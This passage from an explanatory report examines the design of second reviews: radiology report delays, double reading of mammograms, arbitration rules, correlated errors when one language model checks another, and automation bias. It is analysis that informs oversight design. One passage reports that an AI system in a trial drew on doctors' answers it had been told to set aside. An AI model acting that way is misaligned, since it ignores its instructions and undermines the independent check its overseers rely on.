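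Delay seems to have mattered for some of the called-back patients. When the final report took more than nine hours, 24.4% needed inpatient care, compared with 17.2% when it came sooner. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were 65% higher (odds ratio 1.65). Late reports were not associated with more adverse outcomes (odds ratio 1.00), but 41 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Adverse outcomes varied more clearly by illness, affecting 11.3% of patients with digestive diseases and 3.9% of those with neurological ones.

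An evaluation in Nottingham found many more disagreements because it counted every difference between the two reports, not only those that led to a call-back. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, reviewed 993 overnight scans from three weeks in 2022. Consultants changed something in 14.5% of the reports, and in 5.6% the difference could have altered the patient's treatment. Most of these more serious discrepancies were findings the trainee had not mentioned. Two years later, the patients' notes and follow-up scans showed no documented harm from any of the discrepancies.

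This is somewhat reassuring about next-morning review, but only 56 scans had a discrepancy that could have changed treatment. If one in twenty such patients came to harm, a sample of 56 would have about a 6% chance of including no one who was harmed. The evaluation also counted only harm that someone had recorded.

Most errors in emergency imaging can wait to be corrected, and the share is higher for plain X-rays. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, looked at 16,111 X-rays that emergency doctors in West Virginia had read out of hours. Radiologists disagreed with 1,044 of the readings the next morning. Three quarters of the disagreements needed no action, and most of the rest needed only a phone call. About 20 patients had to come back. Two of the errors, both involving small collapsed lungs, carried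 a risk of serious harm, but neither patient suffered obvious lasting effects.

A correction made in the morning helps only if it reaches the patient. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) covers two Toronto emergency departments, where doctors logged 28 significant misreadings among 18,185 images over six months. The corrections came after 8.6 hours on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had already left by then. The doctors reached them all by phone. They thought the errors had caused extra pain in five cases and a longer hospital stay in seven, but no deaths and no change in anyone's long-term outcome. Busy doctors had to log the cases themselves, so some misreadings probably went unrecorded.

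According to UCSF Radiology's *New Clinical Program*, about 16% of patients at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital have no stable housing, which makes them harder to reach if they need to return. The hospital therefore can't rely on phone calls to bring patients back when it finds an error after they leave. Two hospitals could make the same errors and find them equally fast, but differ in the share they can still correct.

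### Paying for a senior reader at night

A hospital can avoid the wait by having senior radiologists on duty at night. From July to December 2022, San Francisco General had them give the final reading of emergency CT and MRI scans taken between 5pm and midnight, about 5,000 in all. Disagreements on later re-reading fell by 55% compared with the same months of 2021. Some of that drop is automatic, because a scan reported by a senior radiologist no longer has a trainee's report to correct. The figure also doesn't measure how many patients were better off.

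Toronto also added senior cover outside normal hours, mainly to get final reports out sooner. The share of overnight CT scans with a final report within the target time rose from 55% to 89%. A faster final report leaves less time for harm to build up, even when the emergency doctor has already acted on the trainee's version.

Bruno, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage in academic medical centers*, argue that round-the-clock senior cover could make care worse. Under the traditional arrangement, every overnight scan gets two separate readings, the second often by a specialist in that part of the body. With a senior radiologist on shift, the hospital usually gives up both the second reading of every scan and the specialist, and pays a good deal more. From their review of earlier studies, they conclude that trainees' error rates are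 already low enough that senior cover may not improve accuracy much.

Hospitals are choosing between an earlier check by whichever senior radiologist is on duty and a later one by a specialist. The later check can be better if the specialist catches more errors and nearly all the harm can still be avoided in the morning. None of these studies randomly assigned nights to one arrangement or the other and then counted harmed patients, so the two sides argue from disagreements between readers, call-backs and cost.

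### What the later reviewer knows, and what can still be undone

The antibiotic trials and the radiology studies show that checking later makes sense only when better evidence arrives in the meantime and the harm is still reversible when it does.

Both conditions hold for most antibiotic orders. Culture results arrive within a few days, and the harm from an unneeded drug builds up a day at a time, so a reviewer on day three can prevent much of it. But if a patient with a severe bloodstream infection gets a drug that doesn't work against it, a culture result on day three may come too late. So it makes sense to check at the start that the treatment is strong enough, and to check a few days later whether it is stronger or longer than the patient needs. At Johns Hopkins, prior approval did better on day 1 and later review did better on day 3, which supports splitting the work this way.

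A senior reader could check an overnight scan at 2am, since all the evidence is already available, but the hospital waits because senior readers are scarce and expensive at night. It could pay for an earlier check if the harm from waiting justified the cost, which it probably doesn't for most patients. The exceptions are patients whose conditions get worse within hours, such as someone with appendicitis that the trainee's report missed and the emergency doctor mistook for a stomach bug. The Korean figures on digestive disease suggest that these patients have the most to gain from a senior reading before they go home.

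Breast screening meets the first condition but not the second. By the time symptoms reveal a missed cancer, the tumour has had months or years to grow, so an early second reading is worth having even though the second reader has no more information than the first.

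## What a second reading adds, and who settles disagreements

With no extra evidence to go on, the second reader of a mammogram can help only by finding cancers that the first reader missed.

Suppose two readers each find 80 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are independent, the second reader finds 80% of the 20 cancers the first missed, which is 16, and together they find 96. But some tumours are hard for anyone to see, so the two readers tend to miss the same ones. If the second reader finds only 40% of the first reader's misses, that adds 8 cancers, and the pair finds 88. Together they then miss 12 cancers instead of 4, even though each reader still finds 80 of every 100.

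In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs are wrong and each error does $1,000 of harm, a second reviewer like this is worth $1.60 per output if the two reviewers miss errors independently, and 80 cents if they tend to miss the same ones.

### Why shared blind spots matter more than skill

A weaker second reader can add more than a stronger one. If the first reader finds 80 of 100 cancers, a second who finds only 60, but whose 60 include 12 of the 20 the first missed, brings the pair's total to 92. A stronger second reader who finds the same 80 and 8 of the other 20 brings it to 88. When choosing a second reviewer, knowing how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch is more useful than knowing how many errors they catch overall.

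Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two checkers miss shares *m1* and *m2* of the errors, the share that both miss is

*m1* × *m2* + *ρ* × √(*m1*(1 − *m1*)) × √(*m2*(1 − *m2*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. In the example the first term is 4% and the second is *ρ* × 16%, so a joint miss rate of 12% means a correlation of 0.5. The joint rate can never be higher than the better checker's own miss rate. Two checkers who miss 10% and 5% of errors will both miss 0.5% if they are independent, and as much as 5% if every error the better one misses also gets past the other. That is a tenfold difference with no change in either one's accuracy.

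### 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what a second human reader adds. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's opinion. The programme had no arbitration, so it recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both |
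|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| False alarms per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but with more false alarms per cancer than the first reader. The extra cancers were also somewhat less dangerous. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some may have been slow-growing and harmless.

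These figures also suggest that the two readers tended to miss the same cancers. The first reader missed 250 cancers that came to light before the next screen. The second reader found 82 of these, or about a third, a separate check prompted by the staff who take the images found six, and the remaining 162 were interval cancers. The first reader had found 71% of all the cancers, so an equally good, fully independent second reader would have found about 178 of the 250.

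Shared blind spots explain only part of that gap, because many interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram at all. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which 20% to 25% were visible in hindsight. If a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers were visible, the first reader found about 83% of all the visible cancers, and the second found about 64% of those the first had missed. On this estimate, the readers still shared blind spots, but much smaller ones.

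Coolen and colleagues also point out that the first readers knew a colleague would look at every case. They might have read differently without a second reader, so the study can't show exactly how a programme with one reader would perform.

### When one AI model checks another

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and the same arithmetic applies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, a second model may catch fewer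 of the first one's errors than its own accuracy suggests.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are differences of opinion.

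The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from a different developer reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the particular pair makes more sense than relying on the developers being different.

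Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, got a more encouraging result with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the material found 56 of them when it reviewed the work in a fresh session. A second review by the same model found 8 more, while a second review by a model from another developer found 29 more, for a total of 85. But the outside model may simply have been the better reviewer. On the material where the comparison was possible, two reviews by the outside model found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also used an automatic matching program to determine which errors had been found, and nobody checked its results by hand.

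Measuring overlap normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial way round this by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error that can be identified without an answer key. The test can't detect cases where both models confidently choose the false claim.

In the mixed set of oversight tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining the two sets of judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Most of the possible gain was lost because the combination often failed to pick the humans' answer on those items. The same problem arises in breast screening when only one reader flags a possible cancer and someone has to decide whether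 it is a false alarm.

### AI as the second reader in London

To compare the human and AI pathways for their 45,602 women, Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. The readers first looked at the woman's current and any earlier images. For cases from the AI pathway, they then saw the first reader's opinion and the areas the tool had marked as suspicious, but no confidence score.

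The table shows the share of cancers each pathway would have recalled. "Before" means recalling every woman either reader flagged, and "after" means following the arbitrators' decisions.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
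| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pathway with AI flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, about twice as many as two human readers did. After arbitration, only 12 were still flagged. The AI tool had detected many cancers early, but the pairs of arbitrators decided not to recall most of those women for further tests.

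*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* gives the usual view that arbitration reduces recalls with minimal loss of cancer detection. The London figures roughly support this for cancers that human readers had found at the time. The loss is much larger among cancers that surfaced later, and a programme that counts only cancers found at screening won't detect that loss.

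The arbitrators did prevent many false alarms, cutting them in the AI pathway from about 5,300 to about 1,440, but they also cut the number of cancers recalled by about 117. About 33 healthy women were spared a recall for each cancer dismissed. The Dutch programme accepted 6.5 false alarms for each cancer its second reader added, so by that standard, recalling every woman sent to arbitration would have caused too many false alarms for the extra cancers found.

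The AI tool had flagged 93 of the 117 dismissed cancers. Of these 93, 13 were found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled the tool on 2,307 women who had no cancer, so they were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled it.

There is a further defence of the arbitrators. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the tool had not marked the cancer. It had flagged the right woman but pointed to the wrong place. An arbitrator who looks at the marked area, sees healthy tissue and dismisses the flag has judged that evidence correctly. The tool's verdict on a woman is simply its highest-scoring mark, so its success in these cases was at least partly luck. (The score also draws on the images as a whole, so it may not have been entirely luck.)

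This defence applies to 43% of the cases with a known location. In the other 48 cases, the tool had marked at least one cancer correctly, and in 24 of those it had marked nothing else that could distract the arbitrators. The experts who recorded the locations knew where a cancer had later appeared, so some of these tumours may have been too faint to justify a recall. But the 13 cancers from the original screen, at least, were visible enough for a human reader to flag.

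Earlier images may explain some of the dismissals. Three quarters of the 93 women had a previous mammogram available, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI pathway. An area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, and the arbitrators knew that the tool didn't use earlier images. False marks may also have made them doubt the tool. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so they had had little chance to learn when to trust its marks.

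The wrong marks also weaken the case for the AI tool itself. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google, which made the tool, report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that it detected 25% of interval cancers by itself in a larger companion study. In the London data it detected 27%, but only 16% if it also had to mark the right place. Better arbitration could therefore have caught fewer cancers than the "before" columns suggest.

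### AI after two human readers in Aberdeen

A study in north-east Scotland kept both human readers and added the AI tool as a further check. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on 10,889 women screened in 2023 in the GEMINI project. Ordinary double reading and arbitration came first, without anyone involved seeing the AI tool's results. If the readers decided against a recall but the tool had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the tool's marks in front of them.

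The tool flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra step raised the total by 10.4%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women. That is slightly more than the 0.8 per 1,000 that the second human reader added in the Netherlands, even though two people had already read these images. The extra step also produced fewer false alarms for each additional cancer, four compared with 6.5 in the Netherlands. The programmes differ too much for a close comparison, but the result suggests that the cancers the tool missed were different enough from those the readers missed for the tool to be useful.

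The senior readers dealt with most flags quickly.

| Length of extra review | Women reviewed | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Readers finished 63% of the reviews in half a minute or less, but they spent longer on the cases they went on to recall, and they often had a simple reason for dismissing a case. In 54% of the dismissed cases an earlier mammogram showed no notable change, and in 30% the marked area looked benign. The short review times therefore don't necessarily mean that tired experts were dismissing cases without much thought because the machine is usually wrong.

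Nobody yet knows how many cancers the extra reviewers dismissed, because De Vries and colleagues don't have the three years of follow-up that would reveal interval cancers among the other 1,290 women. The London researchers could identify the arbitrators' mistakes only because they had that follow-up. GEMINI shows that the extra review found 11 cancers, but not what share of the tool's correct flags the reviewers upheld.

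The AI tool may not be the only reason the 11 cancers were found, either. The senior readers had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones, and four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration. A third look by experienced readers with a lower threshold might have found some of the 11 without AI. Separating the two effects would have required the same readers to re-examine a sample of women whom the tool had not flagged.

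The extra review took place after double reading but before the women received their results, so it was a pre-decision review. *Experience of mammography AI in a UK screening centre*, by Lip, Philip and colleagues, explains that the clinic held the results of flagged cases for 72 hours and reviewed them every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The longest gap between review days was three days, so the hold was just long enough. NHS Grampian's *GEMINI Participant Information Sheet* (2022) told women that the readers would consider the AI opinion before making a final decision, and that results might take slightly longer. If the clinic had sent the all-clear letters first, it would have had to tell the 55 women it recalled that their normal result was no longer certain.

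The order also limited the harm the AI tool could do. It could cause an unnecessary recall, but it couldn't prevent one that the human readers had already decided on. In London it replaced a human reader, so any cancer that only that reader would have caught could be missed.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

There are three basic rules for settling a disagreement between two reviewers. The case stops if either reviewer flags it, only if both flag it, or if a third party decides it should.

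In the example with overlapping blind spots, both readers find 72 of the 100 cancers, and each finds another 8 that the other misses. If one flag is enough, the pair finds 88. If both must agree, it finds 72, which is worse than the 80 that one reader finds alone. If a third party decides, the total depends on how many of the 16 disputed cancers that person upholds. At 75% the total is 84. At 50% it is 80, the same as for one reader, so the only possible gain from the two extra people is fewer false alarms. The break-even point is 50% whenever the two readers are equally good at finding cancers.

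Data from Norway make it possible to compare the rules on real cases. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had scored independently from 1 (normal) to 5 (probably cancer). If either gave a score of 2 or more, the two met to decide whether to recall the woman, and consulted a third if they couldn't agree. The first two rows of the table are estimates of what would have happened under the other rules.

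| Rule | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag is enough | 103 | 6.2 to 7.0 | 96 |
| Both must flag | 29 | 4.8 to 4.9 | 24 |
| Discussion decides (actual) | 41 | 6.2 | 34 |

The higher cancer figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a recall would have found every cancer diagnosed later, before or at the next screen, in women the meeting had dismissed. The first row also overstates the false alarms, because a score of 2 means "probably benign", and radiologists would give it less often if it led straight to a recall.

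Even so, the differences are large. Requiring both radiologists to flag a case would have missed at least 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women and prevented about 10 false alarms, or roughly 8 per missed cancer. Acting on either radiologist's flag would have produced at least 75 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. The meetings did well on disputed cases, where they upheld 697 cancers that only one radiologist had flagged and dismissed 340 that surfaced later. The share upheld, about two thirds, is well above the break-even point.

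If two people must approve an action based on an AI output, a flag from either one stops it. The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification works this way. It lets few wrong matches through but blocks more correct ones. If an output instead goes ahead unless both reviewers object, more errors get through than with one reviewer.

Letting either flag stop the case makes sense when stopping causes only a minor problem, such as a short delay while someone looks again. Requiring both flags suits cases where a false alarm does more harm than a miss. Having a third person decide is better when either mistake would do serious harm, provided they can recognise the errors in dispute. In London, the human reader or the AI tool flagged 44 interval cancers, but the arbitrators upheld only 12 of them. The arbitrators were least reliable on the cancers that people find hardest to see, which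 were also the ones where the AI tool had most to add.

A third party can choose something between a full recall and an all-clear. In Norway, women whom the meeting had cleared had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, and Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up. Warren and colleagues mention inviting some women back sooner, or sending those whom the AI flagged with very high confidence straight to further tests. An organisation reviewing AI outputs could similarly let a disputed output go ahead and put it first in line for a later audit.

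## Keeping the reviewer from copying the first answer

Arbitration can settle only the disagreements that reviewers raise, and a second reviewer who has seen the first answer is less likely to disagree with it. Anchoring and automation bias can both cause this. Anchoring is the pull of an answer the reviewer has already seen, whether it came from a person or a machine. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer despite having evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong warning, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

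Either bias can turn two checks into one. In the earlier example with overlapping blind spots, the second reader finds 8 of the 20 cancers that the first missed. If the second reader adopts the first opinion in a quarter of cases, they find only 6. If they always adopt it, as when someone approves every request from an AI agent out of habit, the second check adds nothing, though it costs nearly as much as before and is still recorded as a review by a second person.

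*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both biases in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI made their estimates more accurate overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. When the experts were short of time, the AI's influence was greater and the errors they adopted were larger, though no more frequent.

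A common measure of anchoring is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but family doctors gave an AI tool's cancer risk estimates about 0.54. Moving halfway is about right when the advice is sound and independent, but it is a problem in a review, which is meant to add a judgement that the first answer doesn't already contain.

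### Human pairs in England and the Netherlands

Breast cancer screening software in England can hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader, which is called blinded reading. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readings among 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. About a third of the women had a blinded second reading.

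At women's first screens, when the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's opinion and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. So second readers tended to copy recalls but not all-clears, perhaps because they didn't want to wrongly dismiss a colleague's suspicion.

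The main effect of this kind of copying is that false alarms skip arbitration. It doesn't hide cancers that the first reader missed. Across all screens, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. Since first readers recalled about 5% of women, the difference is roughly 3 women per 1,000 whose cases would have been disputed if the second reader had judged independently.

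The final results fit this explanation. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded reading and 4.16% without. A slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer with blinded reading (22.1% compared with 20.6%). Cancer detection did not clearly differ, at 8.8 per 1,000 women with blinded reading and 8.6 without.

Differences between centres may explain some of this, because most centres used only one of the two arrangements. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they had no second opinion to copy in either case. But blinding was also associated with fewer recalls at the six centres that used both arrangements.

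Blinding had a larger effect on cancer detection in an earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe. Double reading found 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% when not. Blinding also led to about 2.4 more benign biopsies per 1,000 women screened. The Dutch programme had no arbitration. If one reader's flag was enough for a recall, the second reader could change the outcome only for women the first had cleared. In that case, the unblinded Dutch second readers must have been copying all-clears, which the English ones apparently did not. Seeing the first opinion therefore mattered in both studies, but it let through different errors.

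How much a reader defers also depends on the colleague. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to see the first opinion. They agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones. Pairs who agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but the study could easily have missed a difference because it had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings).

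### Wrong answers from AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
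|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. These figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic because, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the study used no real AI system and included a run of 10 correct suggestions to build trust. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without one.

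In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans normal unaided, but only 23% when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

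*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, using a real AI tool. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the tool's marks. On the 14 cancer cases that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in those images when they had the AI, which suggests a less thorough search.

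On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These readers dismissed many of the tool's false alarms but were misled when it marked nothing. English second readers did the opposite, copying a colleague's recalls and ignoring the all-clears. A reader can examine a mark and reject it, but has to keep searching unprompted when there is none.

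Taib and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on reducing the number of cancers that AI tools miss. The obvious way is to make a tool mark more areas, but this slows readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

### Why accurate advice may not help

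Automation bias is easiest to see when the AI's advice is wrong, but accurate advice can also fail to improve a reviewer's judgements. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their judgements on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

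The radiologists did move towards the AI's predictions, but they combined them badly with their own evidence. In a simplified form of the model that Agarwal and colleagues use,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

where *b* and *d* are the weights the radiologist gives to each source. Both should equal 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence should count only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI less weight than their own judgement (*b* was smaller than *d*), and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

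Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow, they should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight and ignores the overlap ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too low if the evidence is separate and too high if it is the same shadow.

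The AI predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or less, would fix only one of the two mistakes. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid both, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

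An AI tool can also change how cautious a reviewer is. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Radiologists double-read all the mammograms and discussed any they flagged. Six weeks later, they did the same with AI marks and scores.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
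|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers, and both figures moved towards the AI's own. The average double reading took 13 seconds instead of 21. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, but the AI tool's threshold, which no radiologist chose, shifted the balance between them.

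The first two rows show that the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original readers had, probably because they noticed that their list contained a great many cancers. They also had no earlier images for comparison, which makes it harder to dismiss a harmless finding.

### When reviewers catch AI errors more often than human ones

People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, already marked by a first reader. Random assignment determined whether the marks came from an AI tool or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which.

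When first readings were equally accurate, second readers had about twice the odds of ending with the right answer if the first reading came from the AI. Most of this advantage came from removing the AI's false alarms. Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. They rejected 63% of its marks on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign lumps.

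Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% after a human first reader. The AI had started with many more false alarms (its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers), and the second readers didn't remove enough of them. They also wrongly dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks, so they raised sensitivity only from 83.6% to 85.2%, compared with 84.3% to 90.7% after a human first reading.

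An organisation that measured only how often its reviewers correct the AI would have rated the AI-first arrangement highly. But reviewers have more to correct when the AI makes more obvious mistakes, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of the quality of the final output.

### Recording a judgement first

Researchers most often suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane says this takes the fewest resources of any protection against anchoring. The evidence that it works is weaker than one might expect, and some of it comes from an experiment Pesapane led.

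In that experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong one in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own judgement before seeing it, they still switched from a correct judgement to the wrong rating in 33.9%. The difference is four cases out of 180, which could easily be chance.

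*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, also found no clear benefit from having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In the trial, 70 doctors worked through difficult written cases with an AI system based on GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% before getting any help from the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points.

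The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so moving towards its answer usually helped them. The trial can't show how judging first would affect a reviewer whose main job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. Sticking to a first judgement protects against a wrong AI answer but hurts when the AI is right, as it was about many of the interval cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed.

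An AI system can also anchor on the doctor's answer. In the trial's judgement-first group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but transcripts suggested that it drew on them anyway. A system meant to give a second opinion should therefore not receive the first one until it has produced its own.

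Judging first added about 57 seconds per case to a baseline of ten and a half minutes. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds, and only this difference was statistically significant. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs are wrong and each error does $1,000 of harm, an extra minute of review at $40 an hour pays for itself if it raises the share of errors caught by about seven percentage points.

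A recorded first judgement makes it possible to see what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists rated 223 breasts unaided and reconsidered each rating four weeks later with AI output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings. Of the cases that experts judged suspicious, the share that the trainees also rated suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Nobody reconsidered the images without AI, so a second look alone might have produced some of the gain. But a hospital with such records can count how often its AI turns a wrong judgement into a right one, and how often it does the reverse.

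### What mock jurors think of reading twice

Judging first may also protect the reviewer legally. In a 2026 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage.

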